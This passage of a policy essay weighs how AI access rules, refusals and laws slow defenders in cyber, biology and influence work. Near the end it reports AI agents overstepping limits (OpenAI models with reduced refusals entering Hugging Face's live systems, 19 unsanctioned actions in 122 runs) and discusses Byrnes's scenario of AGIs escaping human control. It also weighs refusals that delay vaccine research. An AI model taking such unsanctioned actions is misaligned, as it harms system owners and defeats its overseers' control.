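Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. The intruder at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had 28 hours in total, so a victim who applied after the first alert would have received permission too late. An organization that applies before an attack avoids this delay.

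Small organizations face a more lasting problem, because they usually depend on outside security staff. Approval for Anthropic's program covers only work on an organization's own systems. A firm that protects clinics needs a second approval, which takes about a week, and its staff must run the model themselves and give the clinic only finished results. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. These rules make misuse harder, but they also slow the outside help that hospitals and small firms need most.

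Some defenders won't qualify. Anthropic considers whether somebody could compel an organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services. Lower prices help a water company that can't afford the model, but not one that fails the vetting.

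The most harmful limit may be one that the defender sets for itself. No AI developer prevents an organization from letting software disconnect, on its own, a server that seems to be under attack. If the software raised one false alarm a week and each took the server offline for 15 minutes, the server would be down for 13 hours a year, less than half as long as the Dutch intruder had in a single break-in. A help desk could accept this. A hospital's medication system might need a person to confirm each shutdown, but the hospital could still let the software block large data transfers on its own.

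### Refusals in biology and influence work

Axios reports that Anthropic's public model Fable 5 passes some high-risk biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This may affect researchers who work on vaccines against dangerous viruses, because their questions can resemble an attacker's.

Refusals can matter even when they add little to the total time needed to develop a vaccine. If they had stretched Moderna's two days of vaccine design to six, the time from genome to authorization would have grown by about 1%, but an outbreak that doubles every five days grows 1.7-fold in those four extra days. With an unfamiliar virus, where AI might save months of searching for a target, refusals that added a month would let the same outbreak double six times. Developers can avoid most of this delay by vetting vaccine laboratories before an outbreak.

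Refusals by chatbots matter less for DNA screening, because a more permissive model wouldn't make the remaining suppliers screen their orders.

The restrictions barely affect platforms that look for fake accounts, because comparing login times doesn't require a model that will write propaganda. A platform that wants sample propaganda to train a detector can generate it with an open-weight model. Anthropic bans election interference in every tier of its cyber program, but defensive work doesn't require it.

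### The head start from holding back strong models

Withholding a powerful model from the public keeps it from attackers for a while, but it also leaves most defenders with a weaker one, which falls further behind at some tasks than at others. Anthropic found that its public model, Claude Opus 5, had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially behind the restricted Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Epoch AI explains that an attacker needs both abilities. A defender who finds a flaw can often repair it without building an attack, so being limited to a model like Opus 5 hinders attackers more than defenders.

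In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its first partners on April 7, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November. In June Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The later Windows experiment suggests that open-weight models were still well behind at finding flaws, though it didn't test whole attacks.

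How many flaws defenders can fix in four to seven months depends on who does the repairs. Volunteers were patching about three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported. At that pace they would patch about 360 in four months and 630 in seven, or 8% to 14% of the reports still open in November. Customers of Claude Security, who repair their own code, patched about 100 flaws a day in the product's first weeks, a rate that would fix 12,000 to 21,000 in four to seven months.

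Glasswing's overall record is weaker than the customers' pace suggests. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian report, lists more than 9,300 patches released by October, compared with more than 135,000 flaws found. That is about 7%, although the true share is probably higher because many partners didn't disclose their repairs.

Installing patches also uses up part of the head start. The median installation time is 43 days, so a patch released in the last six weeks before attackers catch up will often be installed too late. Attackers can also learn from the patches. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* reports that Mythos Preview, working on its own, turned eight of 18 Firefox patches and eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows into working attacks. The Windows attacks gave an ordinary user full control.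 Once an open-weight model can do this, each new patch will expose the machines that don't have it yet. Defenders may gain more by using the head start to set up automatic updates than by finding another thousand flaws.

A delay of this length is too short for most biological defenses. The American screening policy of November 2026 takes full effect eleven months after its adoption, and installing filters in thousands of buildings would probably take years. The British estimate covers only cyber tasks, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. In influence operations, the restrictions have little head start left to protect. An open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop was already persuasive in the 2025 trials, and the operator's main difficulty is finding an audience.

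### Laws against entering other people's machines

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids access to a computer without authorization, and many other countries have similar laws. These laws make no general exception for someone who breaks in to help. A security company that finds 10,000 vulnerable cameras can warn the owners, but it can't log in and change the passwords.

Hajime, a program released anonymously in 2016, showed what defenders might gain by ignoring the law. It broke into the same sort of devices as Mirai and then blocked the connections Mirai used to get in. Within months it had spread to roughly 300,000 devices, and researchers never saw it attack anyone. But the protection disappeared whenever an owner restarted the device, because Hajime didn't repair the underlying weakness. In 2017 another program, BrickerBot, permanently disabled insecure devices instead.

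Governments can legally enter some private computers to defend them. In April 2021, a US court let the FBI enter hundreds of privately owned email servers and delete tools that intruders had left there. The operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the intruders had used, and it did not install the missing patches. The court's authority did not extend to servers abroad. Legal limits delay this part of cyber defense and leave some machines unrepaired.

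Companies have good reasons to accept that disadvantage. Attackers usually work through other people's machines, so a company that struck back at Mirai would have disabled strangers' cameras. The law also lets a company do nearly everything that protects its own network. It can filter traffic, disconnect servers and delete the intruder's files from them without asking anyone.

### Medical trial rules

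The rules on testing vaccines delay defenders more than any limit on AI. Moderna began the final trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, with about 30,000 volunteers, on July 27, 2020, and the United States authorized the vaccine 144 days later. That was 42% of the time between the publication of the virus's genome and the authorization. A defender with unrestricted AI would have had to wait just as long, because the testing rules apply no matter who or what designs the vaccine.

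Giving the vaccine to the public without that trial would have saved most of the 144 days, at least for doses that factories had already made, but it would have been risky. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyze, per 100,000 people, or about 450 cases in all. The same risk would be easy to accept against a virus that was killing one patient in ten.

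A possible compromise is a challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for natural infections. British researchers first infected volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in March 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Before the next outbreak, regulators could decide when they would allow such a trial. They would still need ordinary safety data from many more people, and challenge trials are hard to justify for a deadly disease with no treatment.

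### Limits on political speech

American free-speech law prevents the government from ordering a platform to delete most lawful opinions, even if a foreign operator wrote them. The platform has the best data and the most direct control, and it faces the fewest legal limits because it can delete fake accounts under its own rules. The law matters more if a platform refuses to act, or if a false report appears hours before the polls close, too late for a court to rule.

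A government could run its own covert accounts to answer hostile ones, but a real attempt suggests it wouldn't gain much. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of fake accounts that had promoted pro-Western messages for years. Meta later linked it to people associated with the US military. Only 19% of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers, so even a state with a huge budget couldn't easily build an audience.

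Laws on AI persuasion mostly require disclosure. Since October 2025, European Union rules have required labels on political advertisements, and in 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's prior consent. These rules do little to hinder a defender who wants to correct a false story. In the election experiments, participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their minds.

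### Whether caution forbids the defenses that matter

Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* makes the general argument that caution can put defenders at a disadvantage against a dangerous AI that escapes human control. The defenders might have good AI systems of their own, but they would approve only plans that they understand and that the law permits. If the plans that would work are aggressive or illegal, such as breaking into other people's computers to remove the threat, cautious defenders will reject them. The attacker has no such limits, so the defenders may lose even if they have more resources.

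The argument that restrictions hold back the defender is much weaker when the attackers are small, because many of the defenses that work against them are ordinary and legal. Companies can update their software, keep backups and require security keys. Governments can store respirators and pay for cleaner air, and platforms can show new accounts' posts to fewer people. Where these defenses are missing, it is usually because nobody has paid for them or made them compulsory, and DNA screening needs more laws to support it.

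Byrnes's argument still partly holds where ordinary measures can't stop the attacker. Nobody may legally repair millions of abandoned devices around the world, so attackers could use them to build another botnet like Mirai. If AI and better laboratory tools ever let a lone person make a pandemic pathogen without ordering anything suspicious, the only way left to prevent the attack might be the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes, which most democracies would forbid. A less restricted AI could sort through the recordings faster, but the ban on making them would remain.

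Unrestricted defensive AI is also risky in itself, because agents may attack systems that nobody asked them to touch. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced refusals got into Hugging Face's live systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Digital Trends reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with the developers' filters switched off.
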